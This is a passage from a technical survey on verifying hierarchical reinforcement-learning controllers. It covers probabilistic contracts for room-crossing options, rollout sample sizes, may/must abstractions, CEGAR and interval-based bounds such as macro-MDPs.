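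If the plan is a simple chain, the result is an equal split. A requirement of 0.95 over five rooms gives each room 0.95^(1/5) = 0.990, and over twenty rooms, 0.9974. An equal split is not necessarily the easiest to achieve, because the objective does not count an increase from 0.50 to 0.51 as easier than one from 0.98 to 0.99.

The algorithm then repeatedly picks the subsystem that is furthest below its requirement, trains it for a while, estimates its success rate and solves the splitting problem again. A subsystem's requirement can never fall below the success rate it has already achieved. Once the subsystem has used up its training budget, its requirement cannot exceed that rate either, so the other subsystems have to make up the difference or the plan has to change. The algorithm stops when the predicted success is high enough or when no split can work.

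### The labyrinth experiments

Neary and colleagues tested this on a labyrinth with twelve subsystems, most of which cross one room. Some rooms contain lava. The grid version has 1,600 states, and each action has a 10% chance of producing a different action's effect. The agent has to reach the goal with probability 0.95.

The shortest route uses four subsystems and passes through the lava rooms. After 600,000 training steps, two of the four had requirements of 1.0 and the other two had requirements of 0.97 (0.975 before rounding, since 0.975² ≈ 0.95). By 800,000 total steps, the subsystem for the upper lava room had used its budget of 500,000 steps, and its estimated success rate was 0.88, below its requirement. The algorithm then switched to a longer route that avoids the lava and uses five other subsystems, each with a requirement of 0.99. These met their requirements, and the whole system's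 success rate passed 0.95 after fewer than two million total steps.

A single agent trained on the whole labyrinth needed about 30 million steps. Neary and colleagues say the comparison is unfair because their method knows the entry and exit sets in advance.

They repeated the experiment with two harder versions:

- In one, the agent sees only a 140 × 140 pixel image of its surroundings. The subsystem for the lava room reached 0.94, which gave a prediction of 0.91 for the whole task, so the algorithm again changed the route.
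- In the other, the agent rolls a ball through a physics simulation. The layered system met the requirement after 450,000 steps, while a single agent still failed after more than 13 million.

In the grid labyrinth, the high-level model's predictions closely matched the success rates the researchers measured by running the whole system. The experiments are good evidence that the method can direct training and choose routes, but they are weaker as verification because of how the researchers obtained the success rates.

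### The worst entry state and the average one

The theorem requires the lowest success probability over all entry states. In the experiments, Neary and colleagues ran 300 rollouts, or trial runs, for each subsystem from randomly sampled entry states, which estimates the average probability instead. They acknowledge that these are only rough estimates of the lower bound, especially for the rolling ball. The ball can enter a room anywhere within half a metre of a marked point and at any speed up to half a metre per second, so it has infinitely many entry states.

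As with the two doors, a good average can hide a bad entry state. Suppose the robot always crosses a room safely from 23 of its 24 entry states and succeeds with probability 0.9 from the remaining one. The average is 0.996, which seems to satisfy a contract at 0.995. But if the robot enters every room in the bad state, it gets through all twenty rooms with probability only 0.9²⁰ = 0.12. Training has the same weakness, because the algorithm also draws starting states evenly from the entry set, so it rewards good average performance.

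Even for the average success rate, 300 rollouts are too few to support a target of 0.95 across all five rooms. Neary and colleagues suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. If 297 of 300 rollouts succeed, it gives a lower bound of 0.90 on the true rate for each room with 99% confidence, or 0.59 for all five. An exact binomial calculation raises these bounds to 0.967 and 0.85. Even 300 successes out of 300 would support only 0.985 for each room.

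### How many rollouts twenty contracts need

If an analyst establishes a contract at 0.995 for each of the twenty rooms, then by the theorem the robot crosses all of them with probability at least 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905.

To be 99% confident in all twenty contracts together, the analyst can allow each one a twentieth of the 1% risk of error, or 0.0005. If a room's true success rate were below 0.995, the chance of seeing n successes in a row would be below 0.995ⁿ. The analyst therefore needs

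n ≥ ln(0.0005) / ln(0.995), or 1,517 rollouts per room

This makes 30,340 rollouts in total, all successful. For an overall probability of 0.99, each room needs about 15,100 rollouts, or some 300,000 in total.

A perfect record is hard to achieve. Even if each crossing has a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, far better than the contract requires, the chance of seeing no failures in 30,340 rollouts is only about 5%. Allowing one failure per room raises the number of rollouts needed to about 2,000 per room. The analyst has to decide in advance how many failures to allow, because someone who keeps starting again will eventually get a series without failures.

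Testing the whole run takes at most 46,000 simulated steps, compared with about 1.5 million for the contracts. If 46 complete runs produced no failures, the analyst would have 99% confidence in the same overall figure of 0.905. Complete runs also use the doorway positions the robot actually reaches, so the analyst does not have to choose which entry states to sample. However, the result applies only to this sequence of rooms. If the building changes, the analyst has to start again, whereas contracts remain valid in any order.

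That advantage requires contracts that hold from every entry state, which the 1,517 rollouts do not establish. They support 0.995 only for the distribution of entry states the analyst sampled. Testing each of the 24 entry states separately in each of the 20 rooms takes 2,151 rollouts for each combination, or just over a million in total. If all the rooms share one template but there are 100 levels of wear, the total is about 5.9 million.

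### Three ways to establish a contract

Sampling is not the only method, and for many blocks it is not the best one.

| Method | What it needs | What it covers | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check of the block | A finite model with known probabilities | Every entry state | The block is too large for memory, or the real robot fails more often than calculated |
| Short-horizon reachability analysis | Equations for the motion, with limits on disturbances | Every state in a continuous entry region | The calculated region spreads until it touches an obstacle, although no simulated run does |
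| Sampling | A simulator or the real system | The entry distribution that the analyst sampled | Success varies between entry states, or the whole system does worse than the product of the contracts |

An exact check uses the same backward sweeps as ordinary model checking, but on a single block and with a fixed policy. T sweeps give the reach-avoid probability from every entry state, and the lowest is the contract's p. For the room template at every level of wear, this takes the 25 million state updates counted earlier. The 5.9 million rollouts could take up to 300 million simulated steps and would give only a statistical answer. Neary and colleagues' grid labyrinth has 1,600 states and a known chance of slipping, so it is small enough for an exact check, which would have removed the doubt about the worst entry state.

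The result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model, some of which may also be estimated from samples. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) treats each segment of a racing track as a separate scenario in which the car moves on a grid. The paper uses simulated observations from every state in each segment to estimate how well a neural network recognises the car's situation.

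Reachability analysis starts with the whole entry region and calculates, step by step, a region that is certain to contain every state the system could reach. If that region never touches the unsafe set and ends up inside the exit region before the deadline, the contract holds with p = 1. The calculated region is always somewhat too large, and the excess grows with each step, so the method suits a single room better than a run of 1,000 steps.

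Ivanov and colleagues used it for their racing car, which steers by 1,081 laser distance measurements. For each of five types of track segment (straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right), they verified that the car gets safely from an entry region to an exit region. They then checked that the car can pass safely from the exit region of any type to the entry region of any other. These results prove that the simulated car can complete a track of any length made of these segments. Because each contract has p = 1, the guarantee does not weaken as the track gets longer. With p = 0.995, it would fall to 0.905 after twenty contracts. To get p = 1, the proof has to assume fixed limits on everything that could disturb the car.

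They also addressed how a system detects when to switch from one behaviour to another. A separate network predicts the segment type from laser measurements, but it can mistake a sharp turn for a straight section while the corner is out of range. The researchers therefore verified the controllers and the predictor together, including the predictor's mistakes. To find suitable entry and exit regions, an algorithm fits boxes to simulated runs and then tries to prove that they work.

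When the order of the behaviours is not fixed, *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) combines reachability analysis of each controller with a search over possible sequences. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023) addresses the harder case of random, unknown dynamics.

Many tools for checking neural networks prove only that a policy never picks a forbidden action for a given range of inputs, which is a narrower guarantee than any of these methods gives. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and regard it as the most mature kind. It does not establish a contract, because small errors can add up to a crash even if every decision passes the check. Marzari et al. find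 that researchers still lack standard benchmarks for properties that span many steps, which makes it hard to say how large a block current tools can handle. Neural certificates, covered in a later section, are another way to bound the risk over a whole region of states.

The work on one low-level behaviour can carry over to other systems, whichever method the analyst uses. Neary and colleagues built four labyrinths from the same six rooms. They trained three subsystems for the first labyrinth, then reused two of them in the second and trained only one more. Before running the system in the fourth, they predicted that it would meet the 0.95 requirement. The earlier results carried over because each policy observed the agent's position relative to the room's entrance, so it behaved the same way wherever the room was.

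Contracts also limit how much of the overall guarantee is lost when something changes. *VeRecycle* (2025) considers a robot that follows a path through several rooms. Each stage has its own guarantee, and the analyst multiplies these guarantees along the path. When the dynamics change in part of the building, the method calculates how much of each stage's guarantee remains valid, and the planner can then choose a new path through the stages least affected.

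## When a result at the coarse level holds for the detailed system

Neary and colleagues' theorem shows that a lower bound on the probability of success in the high-level model also holds for the detailed system. An analyst may want to use the high-level model to prove other properties, for example that the robot never enters the forklift lane, can always get back to its charger, or stops in the step after an alarm. Whether such a result holds for the detailed system depends on the kind of property and on how the analyst built the high-level model.

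### Why safety carries down and reachability does not

The basic rule is about which moves are possible, so we can leave probabilities aside for now. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, use a function h that assigns every detailed state s to a coarse state h(s), such as the room that contains it. The coarse model approximates the detailed one if it meets two conditions:

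- If the system can start in s, the coarse model can start in h(s).
- If the system can move from s to s′, the coarse model can move from h(s) to h(s′).

A coarse model is an over-approximation if it allows every behaviour of the detailed system, and possibly more. A simulation relation generalises this to cases where a detailed state may correspond to several coarse ones. Whenever a detailed state s corresponds to a coarse state a and the system can move from s to s′, the coarse model must be able to move from a to some a′ that corresponds to s′. For a safety proof, the analyst must also mark a coarse state as unsafe if any of its detailed states is unsafe.

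If the coarse model has no path to an unsafe state, neither does the detailed system. To prove this, suppose the detailed system could reach an unsafe state along the path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The coarse model can start in h(s₀) and has a counterpart for every move, so h(s₀), h(s₁), …, h(sₙ) is a path in the coarse model that ends in a state marked unsafe.

A path in the coarse model does not guarantee a path in the detailed system. Suppose a glass partition divides a room, with the entrance to the west of it and the exit to the east. The coarse model allows a move from the corridor into the room, because the entrance opens onto the western tiles, and a move from the room to the exit, because the eastern tiles adjoin it. The coarse model therefore has a path from the corridor to the exit, although the real robot would have to drive through the glass to follow it.

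Clarke and colleagues prove more generally that a statement true of the coarse model also holds for the detailed system if it is about what happens on all paths, but not necessarily if it claims that some path exists. For example, finding a way forward in the coarse model does not show that the detailed system is free of deadlock, so an analyst has to prove that the system always makes progress. A footnote adds that one of the three authors thinks people should want this guarantee anyway, because a system that will do something useful is preferable to one that might.

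Their method derives the coarse transitions from the program text by replacing each basic operation with a coarse version, so no one has to build the detailed model first. This can add transitions that a tighter coarse model would not have, which makes some proofs fail but never makes an unsafe system pass. They used it to verify a pipelined arithmetic circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

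A smaller example, a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, shows how the choice of coarse model limits what can be proved. Clarke and colleagues replaced most of the numbers in the circuit with their remainders after division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32, one divisor at a time. The product of these divisors, 110,880, exceeds the 65,536 possible outputs, so an output with all five correct remainders must be correct. The checks took less than 30 minutes on a workstation of the time, while checking the same formulas on the full circuit was impractical.

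However, the specification did not require a result when the circuit signalled an overflow, so a circuit that always signalled one would have passed. Clarke and colleagues closed this gap with another coarse model, which records only how many bits each number needs. If the two factors need at most 16 bits in total, the product cannot overflow, and if they need at least 18, it must. At 17 bits, the model cannot determine whether the product overflows.

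### May and must transitions

To prove that the robot can reach something, the analyst needs a stricter kind of coarse transition. A *may* transition from block A to block B means that at least one detailed state in A has a move into B, while a *must* transition means that every detailed state in A does. The over-approximation above consists of *may* transitions.

A path of must transitions always has a counterpart in the detailed system, because the system can move from every state in each block to some state in the next. In the room with the partition, the transition from the room to the exit is only a may transition, because a robot on the western side cannot leave that way. So the coarse model no longer supports the false claim that the robot can get through.

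With both kinds of transition, a coarse check for an unsafe block has three possible outcomes:

- If no path of may transitions leads there, the detailed system is safe.
- If a path of must transitions leads from a starting block to a block that is unsafe throughout, the detailed system can really reach an unsafe state.
- Otherwise, the coarse model is too coarse to decide.

Larger blocks make the undecided case more common, because a merged block has every may transition that either original block had, but has a must transition only where every state in both has a suitable move.

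In *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, Grumberg (2022) distinguishes weak preservation, where truth in the coarse model implies truth in the detailed one, from strong preservation, where the implication goes both ways. Strong preservation is convenient but restrictive. One way to get it is to require that whenever the coarse model can move from state A to state B, every detailed state in A can move to every detailed state in B. Clarke and colleagues found that this generally leaves very little room for simplification.

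Bisimulation is a less demanding two-way match in which each model can match every step of the other. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) uses it for agents described in a logic of actions and their effects. Each high-level action stands for a low-level program, and an abstraction is sound if a suitable bisimulation connects the two levels. The agent can then plan with high-level actions and carry out the plan at the low level. For rooms and doorways, this means that all the detailed states in a block must offer the same possibilities.

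### What disappears between decision points

So far, each coarse step has corresponded to one detailed step. An option that crosses a room, however, takes up to 50 detailed steps, and the high-level model has no states between its start and end. A statement about "the next step" therefore means something different at each level.

Nejati, Gurfinkel and Chechik point out in *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking* that the size of the smallest possible abstraction depends on which properties it has to preserve, and that it can be smaller if those properties don't use the next-time operator, the part of temporal logic that refers to the next step. Invariants and reach-avoid properties do not need this operator, so they can be preserved when time steps are merged, provided the high-level model records what can go wrong within a merged step.

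Ending an option at the first unsafe state keeps the problem in the forklift lane example from going unnoticed. An option that never ends can also go unnoticed. If the robot circles inside a room forever, it never completes the crossing, so a model built only from completed crossings omits this behaviour. A contract's deadline solves this by counting a late crossing as a failure.

Deadlines give only an upper limit on timing, though. If each crossing takes between 30 and 50 steps, the robot reaches room 8 between steps 210 and 350, after seven crossings. If a fire door there closes at step 300, we cannot tell from the high-level model whether the robot gets through.

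Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, keep more of this information. For an option that starts in state x, they store two tables:

- η⁺(x_f, t | x) is the probability that the option first achieves its goal in state x_f after t steps, without having violated a constraint.
- η⁻(x_f, t | x) is the probability that it first fails in x_f after t steps, either by violating a constraint or by reaching a state from which it can no longer achieve the goal.

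Adding up η⁺ over all final states and times gives the reach-avoid probability. Because the tables contain no discount, they distinguish late arrival from failure, and a planner can chain them to predict when and where a sequence of options ends. Recording times makes the tables larger. For a doorway with 24 entry states, 24 exit states and 50 possible durations, η⁺ has 28,800 entries, compared with 576 without times.

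The table below lists what a high-level model needs for some common kinds of statement.

| Statement about the detailed system | What the high-level model needs |
|---|---|
| The robot never enters an unsafe state | All may transitions, and a record of any unsafe state the robot could touch during an option |
| The robot can reach the goal | Must transitions all the way to the goal |
| The robot always reaches the goal eventually | All may transitions, and a proof that every option ends |
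| The robot always reaches the goal within 1,000 steps | All may transitions, and a time limit for every option |
| The robot stops in the step after an alarm | The high-level model cannot express this, so the analyst has to check each option in detail |

Checking each option separately still requires care at the boundaries between options, because if the alarm sounds in the last step of one option, the next option has to respond to it.

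### A fixed controller and everything else that could happen

A high-level model built from options covers only what the robot does while following them. It can over-approximate a controller that chooses among those options and still leave out most of what the motors could do.

Suppose each of the twenty rooms has two options, and both satisfy their contract with probability at least 0.995. Whichever options the planner chooses, the robot gets through all the rooms with probability at least 0.904. But faulty software that sends commands directly to the motors could drive the robot down a stairwell in the first room. The minimum probability over all high-level plans can therefore be higher than the minimum over all policies of the detailed model, and a guarantee against an adversary has to use the minimum over all policies.

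To bound what an adversary could do, the analyst has to consider every action available inside each block, not just those the options use. In an ordinary room, the resulting bound is usually useless because some sequence of commands is sure to hit an obstacle. It becomes useful if the designer adds an interlock that rejects dangerous commands, such as any move towards an obstacle less than a metre away. A bound computed with the interlock in place holds for any controller that runs with it, including options that nobody has trained yet.

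#### Interruptions

Many systems that face no adversary still face interruptions. A robot's operator may press the stop button, a person may step into its path, or its battery may run low. The robot is then in the middle of a room, outside the entry set of every option that starts at a doorway.

To include interruptions, the analyst can add a high-level state such as "interrupted in room 7" and a fallback option that takes the robot to safety. The fallback's contract has to hold from every state in which an interruption could occur, which could be all 5,000 local states of the room instead of the 24 at the doorway. An exact check computes the success probability from all 5,000 anyway, so the extra computation is modest. But the lowest of those 5,000 probabilities is likely to be much lower than the lowest of the 24.

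The situation-calculus paper also covers exogenous actions, which are outside the agent's control. It defines an abstraction as complete if every action that is possible at the high level, including every exogenous one, can also occur at the low level. Completeness prevents false alarms, but a safety proof also needs the converse, that every exogenous action that can affect the robot at the low level has a counterpart in the high-level model.

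#### When the robot interrupts itself

Designers also have a reason to let a robot abandon an option before finishing it, because another option may be better once the robot has slipped. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways that always finishing options reduces performance. One comes from how the agent runs its options after training, and the other from training it to choose options under the wrong assumption about how it will run them.

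A small grid world illustrates both drawbacks. The agent loses one point per step, so each return is the negative of the expected number of steps.

| | Agent finishes every subtask | Agent can switch at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to finish every subtask | −12 | −11 |
| Trained to switch at every step | −14 | −8 |

Allowing an already trained agent to switch saves one step, and training it for switching saves three more. Liu and Jing prove that this order always holds in a two-level hierarchy if each row uses the best policy for its way of running. In deeper hierarchies, part of the order requires an extra condition, such as that each task can itself choose any subtask available to the tasks below it. Without such a condition, switching from above can make the result worse.

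This result concerns reward, and applying it can invalidate a safety proof. The change from −12 to −11 needs no retraining, so an engineer might well make it after the proof is finished. But the proof assumes that every option runs until it stops. A robot that switches options halfway across a room may start the new option in a state that no contract covers.

Extending the contracts to every state in the room is not enough either. Suppose two options lead to different doors, and each would succeed from anywhere in the room with probability 0.995 if allowed to finish. A robot that keeps switching between them could still go back and forth until the deadline. The analyst has to treat the switching rule as part of the controller and check the combination inside the block. The −14 in the table also shows the risk of verifying or testing an agent in one mode and deploying it in the other, since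 the policy that was best with switching became the worst when the agent had to finish every subtask.

### Plans that exist only at the high level

Planning researchers face the same gap between levels when they look for a plan instead of a proof. A top-down planner first finds a sequence of high-level actions and then fills in the details. This is fastest if the hierarchy has the downward refinement property, which means the planner can fill in the details of every high-level solution without going back to change it.

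Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, call this a strong requirement that real hierarchies do not often meet. They model how the amount of search depends on the probability that the planner can refine an abstract plan. For example, if an abstract plan has 20 steps and the planner can refine each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others, only 12% of such plans work, so the planner would have to try about eight on average.

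If an over-approximation contains no plan, the detailed system has none either, because any detailed plan would have a coarse counterpart. So infeasibility carries over to the detailed system but feasibility does not necessarily, for the same reason as with safety and reachability. In Ringstrom and Schrater's main example, a honey badger has to take honey and flowers to a friend, find a key to a mountain door and drink often enough to survive. A planner that ignored thirst would be using an over-approximation, since removing a constraint can only add plans. If it found no route, none would exist, but the badger might still die of thirst on a route it did find.

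This reasoning fails if the high-level model is not an over-approximation, and it is easy to build such a model by accident. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (Srivastava, Russell and Pinto) shows that simple ways of abstracting a solvable real-world problem can produce a model with no solution or with wrong solutions. For instance, if the action "enter the room" requires an empty doorway, the model omits every plan in which the robot squeezes past a chair. An analyst using this model could wrongly conclude that the robot cannot get into the room.

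#### Optimistic and pessimistic bounds

With angelic semantics, a planner can sometimes prove that a high-level plan can succeed, or that it cannot, before choosing the detailed steps. The planner treats a high-level action as the set of all detailed ways to carry it out and calculates two sets of states. The optimistic set contains every state the agent could reach and possibly some it could not, while the pessimistic set contains only states the agent can reach but may omit some. If the optimistic set contains no goal state, the plan cannot work. If the pessimistic set contains one, at least one way of filling in the details will work, and the planner can commit to the high-level plan before finding those details.

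*Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) applies this idea to continuous motion and adds costs. Each high-level action goes from one region to another and has a lower and an upper bound on its cost. The lower bound must not exceed the minimum path cost from the most favourable starting state, and the upper bound must be at least the minimum path cost from the least favourable one. An infinite lower bound means that no path exists. A finite upper bound means that every starting state has a path, so the action is a must transition with a bound on its cost.

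The rule for chaining the bounds resembles the rule for chaining contracts. Upper bounds can be added only if the region where the first action ends lies inside the region where the second begins. If the two regions only partly overlap, the lower bounds can still be added, but the upper bound becomes infinite because the robot might finish the first action where the second cannot begin.

If each room costs between 30 and 50 to cross, twenty rooms cost between 600 and 1,000. A planner can then discard any alternative route with a lower bound above 1,000 without looking at its details. Vega-Brown and Roy prove that this never discards all the best plans, provided the bounds are correct and each refinement keeps every detailed plan that the planner hasn't deliberately pruned. They tested the method on problems such as one where a robot has to press switches in the right order to open doors,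 and found near-optimal plans in problems with 10¹³ states.

"Angelic" means that the agent itself makes the remaining choices. It will fill in the details in its own interest, so one good way of doing so is enough. The controller does not choose what happens on a slippery floor or what a person in the corridor does, so a safety proof has to assume the worst outcome in these cases or use a probability for it. An angelic bound applied to a wet floor would prove only that at least one possible outcome gets the robot across.

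### Intervals in place of single numbers

Probabilities can also have optimistic and pessimistic bounds. Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur (2021), in *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, study robots in continuous space, where a doorway has infinitely many entry states. In one example, the robot cannot reverse, so it can cross a doorway region easily if it enters facing the next room, but has to turn around first if it enters facing the other way.

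Their robust algorithm, R-AVI, keeps one high-level state per region but stores two numbers for each outcome of an option. For a region A, an option o and a next region B, these are

T_inf(A, o, B) = the lowest T(s, o, B) over all states s in A

T_sup(A, o, B) = the highest T(s, o, B) over all states s in A

where T(s, o, B) is the discounted probability that the option takes the robot from s to B. The algorithm treats rewards in the same way. It then runs value iteration twice, once with all the low numbers and once with all the high ones. The best value that the options can achieve from any state in the region lies between the two results. A planner that chooses the best option according to the low numbers also gets a guarantee about its own plan, because every number it used was a worst case and rewards are never negative.

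The same idea works with plain probabilities. For the wide doorway described earlier, with crossing probabilities from 0.98 to 0.999, the interval for twenty rooms is 0.67 to 0.98. The average used earlier gave 0.81, which lies inside the interval but is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The analyst can see from the interval's width how much merging entry states could matter.

Jothimurugan and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the cautious plan can lose compared with the best plan over the same options:

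loss ≤ ((1 − γ)ε_R + Nε_T) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ − Nε_T))

Here N is the number of regions, and ε_T and ε_R are the widths of the widest intervals for outcomes and rewards. The theorem requires Nε_T to be less than 1 − γ because the highest probabilities for different next regions can come from different starting states, so their sum can be too large for the calculation to converge.

With γ = 0.99 and 20 regions, the formula requires outcomes to vary by less than 0.0005 within a region. Even if they vary by only 0.0001 and the reward does not vary at all, the formula allows a loss of up to 25, although a robot that earns a single reward of 1 at the goal can lose at most 1. The formula is useful as advice to make regions small and uniform, but the computed interval is much more informative for a particular system.

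The intervals are sound only if they contain the worst case. Jothimurugan and colleagues say that computing them exactly is intractable in continuous spaces and suggest approximating them from samples. But the lowest sampled value is never below the true minimum, so a sampled interval tends to be too narrow, and a safety proof that relies on it may miss the worst case. Reachability analysis of each option could supply sound bounds where it is practical.

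Their experiments mostly use A-AVI, a more practical algorithm that works with averages and has no guarantee. It alternates between planning and re-estimating the averages from the states the robot reaches under the current plan. Without re-estimation, performance was poor, and the robot often got stuck against walls at the edges of regions, in states that the original samples rarely included.

Jothimurugan and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the regions in mazes of rooms. Small squares at the doorways gave the best results, and regions that each covered a whole room did badly. Squares in the middle of the rooms led to quick learning but longer routes. They conclude that small regions matter more than bottlenecks. Bottlenecks probably matter more for a proof than they did here, because a missing route only makes a learning agent less efficient but leaves a gap in an over-approximation.

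### How model errors add up

All the results so far assume that the detailed model is accurate. If its probabilities are slightly wrong, the errors accumulate over the run. Whether a layered model reduces this accumulation depends on where the layered model's numbers come from.

Let ε be the largest error in a single step, meaning that the model's probability for any set of next states differs from the true one by at most ε. If the model and the real system follow the same policy, we can match their random outcomes so that, as long as their states have agreed so far, they differ after the next step with probability at most ε. The probability that they differ at some point in k steps is then at most kε. So the model's predicted probability of any event during those steps, such as a collision, is wrong by at most kε.

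With an error of ε = 0.001 per step over k = 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A slightly sharper formula, 1 − (1 − ε)^k, gives 0.63, and the error can be that large if the model leaves out a failure that has probability 0.001 at each step.

Now suppose the analyst divides the run into 20 options of 50 steps and calculates each option's outcomes from the same step model. Each option's error is then at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, so the error over all 20 options is at most 20 × 0.05 = 1.

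The bound is tighter if the analyst instead measures the outcome of each whole option. If the error is at most 0.002 per option, the total error over 20 options is at most 20 × 0.002 = 0.04, so a predicted success probability of 0.99 means a true probability of at least 0.95.

| Source of the option's probabilities | Error per option | Bound for 20 options |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from a step model with error 0.001 | 0.05 | 1 |
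| Measured directly | 0.002 | 0.04 |

To get the same 0.04 from a step model, the analyst would have to reduce the error per step by a factor of 25, to 0.00004. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so this would generally take about 625 times as many samples for every state and action.

Measuring whole options also takes many rollouts. The limit of 0.002 has to hold from every entry state, because variation between entry states also counts as model error. In the wide doorway, the average is 0.0095 too high at the edge, which gives a bound of 20 × 0.0095 = 0.19 over twenty rooms. To show with 99% confidence that the failure rates for all 24 entry states in each of 20 rooms are at most 0.002, the analyst needs 5,385 rollouts without a failure for each combination of room and entry state, or about 2.6 million in total.

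The measurements also have to come from the system that the safety claim is about. If the analyst runs those 2.6 million rollouts in a simulator whose steps are each wrong by up to 0.001, the results are accurate to 0.002 per option for the simulator. For the real robot, each option can be wrong by a further 0.05, and the bound for the whole run is again 1. A smaller number of rollouts on the real robot would help detect this error, since they include whatever the simulator leaves out.

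The bound assumes that all the errors push the prediction in the same direction. Random sampling errors in different states partly cancel, so the real discrepancy is often much smaller, but systematic errors, such as assuming too much grip on every floor, do not cancel. A step model is also reusable. If the engineers retrain one option, they can recalculate its outcomes from the step model instead of measuring them again from scratch.

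## Checking the high-level model and refining it where the answer is unclear

When the high-level model is too coarse to decide whether a system is safe, it is often enough to add detail to the small part of the model that causes the doubt. Checking the whole detailed model would also give an answer, but the layers are meant to avoid that.

### Recognising a false alarm

Suppose the room with the glass partition has a stairwell beyond its eastern exit. The coarse model has a path from the corridor through the room to the stairwell, although the robot cannot get past the glass. Clarke, Grumberg and three colleagues introduced an automatic way to remove such false alarms in 2000, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR. It repeats these steps:

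1. Check the coarse model. If it has no path to an unsafe block, the detailed system is safe.
2. If it has one, replay that path in the detailed model by computing, block by block, which detailed states the system can actually reach.
3. If the replay gets to an unsafe state, the alarm is real and the replay shows how the accident happens.
4. If the replay gets stuck, the alarm is false. Split the block where it got stuck and start again.

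Here the replay gets stuck in the room because the robot can reach only the tiles west of the glass, while the tiles next to the stairwell are all east of it. Putting these two groups of tiles in separate blocks removes the path, since no move leads from one group to the other. Tiles that are neither reachable nor next to the stairwell can go in either block. Finding the split with the fewest blocks is NP-hard, so tools use rules of thumb.

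Each round splits at least one block, so the loop must end if the detailed model is finite. But it may end only when every block is a single state, so that the tool has rebuilt the flat model on top of the work of all the earlier rounds. For example, suppose a robot's battery starts with 100 units, each move uses one unit and the robot stops after 80 moves, so the battery never runs out. The coarse model counts moves exactly but distinguishes only "charged" from "empty". The first alarm is a path on which the battery goes from charged to empty in one move. Only a battery at level 1 can do that, so the loop splits off level 1. The next alarm goes from "charged" to level 1 to empty, and the loop splits off level 2. This continues for 80 rounds. If an engineer adds the fact that charge plus moves made always equals 100, the tool finds the proof at once.

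Basic CEGAR also rechecks the whole coarse model after each split. Lazy abstraction, which Henzinger, Jhala, Majumdar and Sutre introduced in 2002, avoids much of this repetition. The checker explores the model as a tree of paths and adds detail only to the branch where the replay got stuck. The other branches keep their coarse blocks and existing results. If all twenty rooms have a glass partition but only room 7 has a stairwell behind it, a lazy tool distinguishes "west of the glass" from "east of the glass" only in room 7. Making that distinction in every room would double the number of room blocks.

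### Refining bounds on a probability

A single path is rarely enough to refute a claim about probability. If the robot's crash probability must be at most 0.01, showing a violation usually takes a set of crash paths whose total probability exceeds 0.01, and some of those paths may exist only in the high-level model. Alternatively, one can compute lower and upper bounds on the crash probability and refine the model when the 0.01 limit falls between them.

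Game-based abstraction, which Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker describe in a 2010 paper, uses one coarse model to compute both a lower and an upper bound on what the best controller can achieve. In the detailed model, only the controller has choices. Merging states into blocks adds another kind of choice, which of a block's detailed states the system is in, and the method gives this choice to a second player. The lower bound assumes that this player always picks the detailed state least favourable to the controller, and the upper bound assumes that it always picks the most favourable one.

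For three of the earlier two-door rooms in a row, the bounds are 0.8³ = 0.512 and 1. These are enough to prove a requirement of 0.5 but not to decide one of 0.9. The two calculations give different choices of door, so the tool splits the block there, without having to replay any paths to locate the problem. The second player also has to pick a real state with all its outcomes together, so the bounds can be tighter than R-AVI's, which use a separate interval for each outcome.

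### The macro-MDP

CEGAR and game-based abstraction change how states are grouped into blocks, whereas Junges and Spaan keep the blocks fixed and refine the numbers assigned to them. Each of their blocks has exactly one entry state, so a room with 24 entry states would count as 24 blocks, which can share a template.

Their high-level model, the macro-MDP, replaces each block with its entry state. A step from that state leads to each exit with the probability that a run inside the block ends there, and the step's reward is the expected reward collected during the run. The reward can represent time or energy, for example, or encode the probability of reaching a target. Under a condition explained below, the macro-MDP and the detailed model have the same best expected reward.

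The simplest way to get the numbers is to analyse every block in turn, which Junges and Spaan call enumeration. For a model with S states in n equal blocks, this replaces one problem of size S with n problems of size S/n and one of size n. The tool never has to hold the whole detailed model in memory, but it still has to analyse every block, and some models have hundreds of thousands of blocks.

#### Intervals for blocks not yet analysed

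To avoid this, Junges and Spaan begin with an interval for each unknown number. Solving the macro-MDP with these intervals gives bounds on the overall result, which are valid however few blocks the tool has analysed.

Their example is a protocol that sends a token over an unreliable channel three times. In each transmission, the sender repeats the token until it arrives, and then the receiver repeats an acknowledgement until that arrives. Every attempt succeeds with probability p, so each half takes 1/p attempts on average and the whole transmission takes 2/p. The channel's quality changes between transmissions, with p between 8/25 and 25/32.

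| Values of p that the tool analyses together | Expected time of one transmission | Bounds on the total time |
|---|---|---|
| 8/25 to 25/32 | 2.56 to 6.25 | 7.68 to 18.75 |
| 8/25 to 2/5, and separately 1/2 to 25/32 | 5 to 6.25 for the poor channels, 2.56 to 4 for the good ones | 10.12 to 14.25 |
| Each value on its own | Exact | About 12.3 |

The bounds in the top row are three times the bounds for one transmission. Those in the middle row equal the bounds for one transmission over a poor channel plus two over good ones: 5 + 2 × 2.56 = 10.12 and 6.25 + 2 × 4 = 14.25.

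How far to refine the model depends on the requirement. If the protocol is allowed an average of 20 time units, the top row already proves that it meets the limit. Proving a limit of 15 requires one split, and proving a limit of 13 requires more splits.

#### Templates

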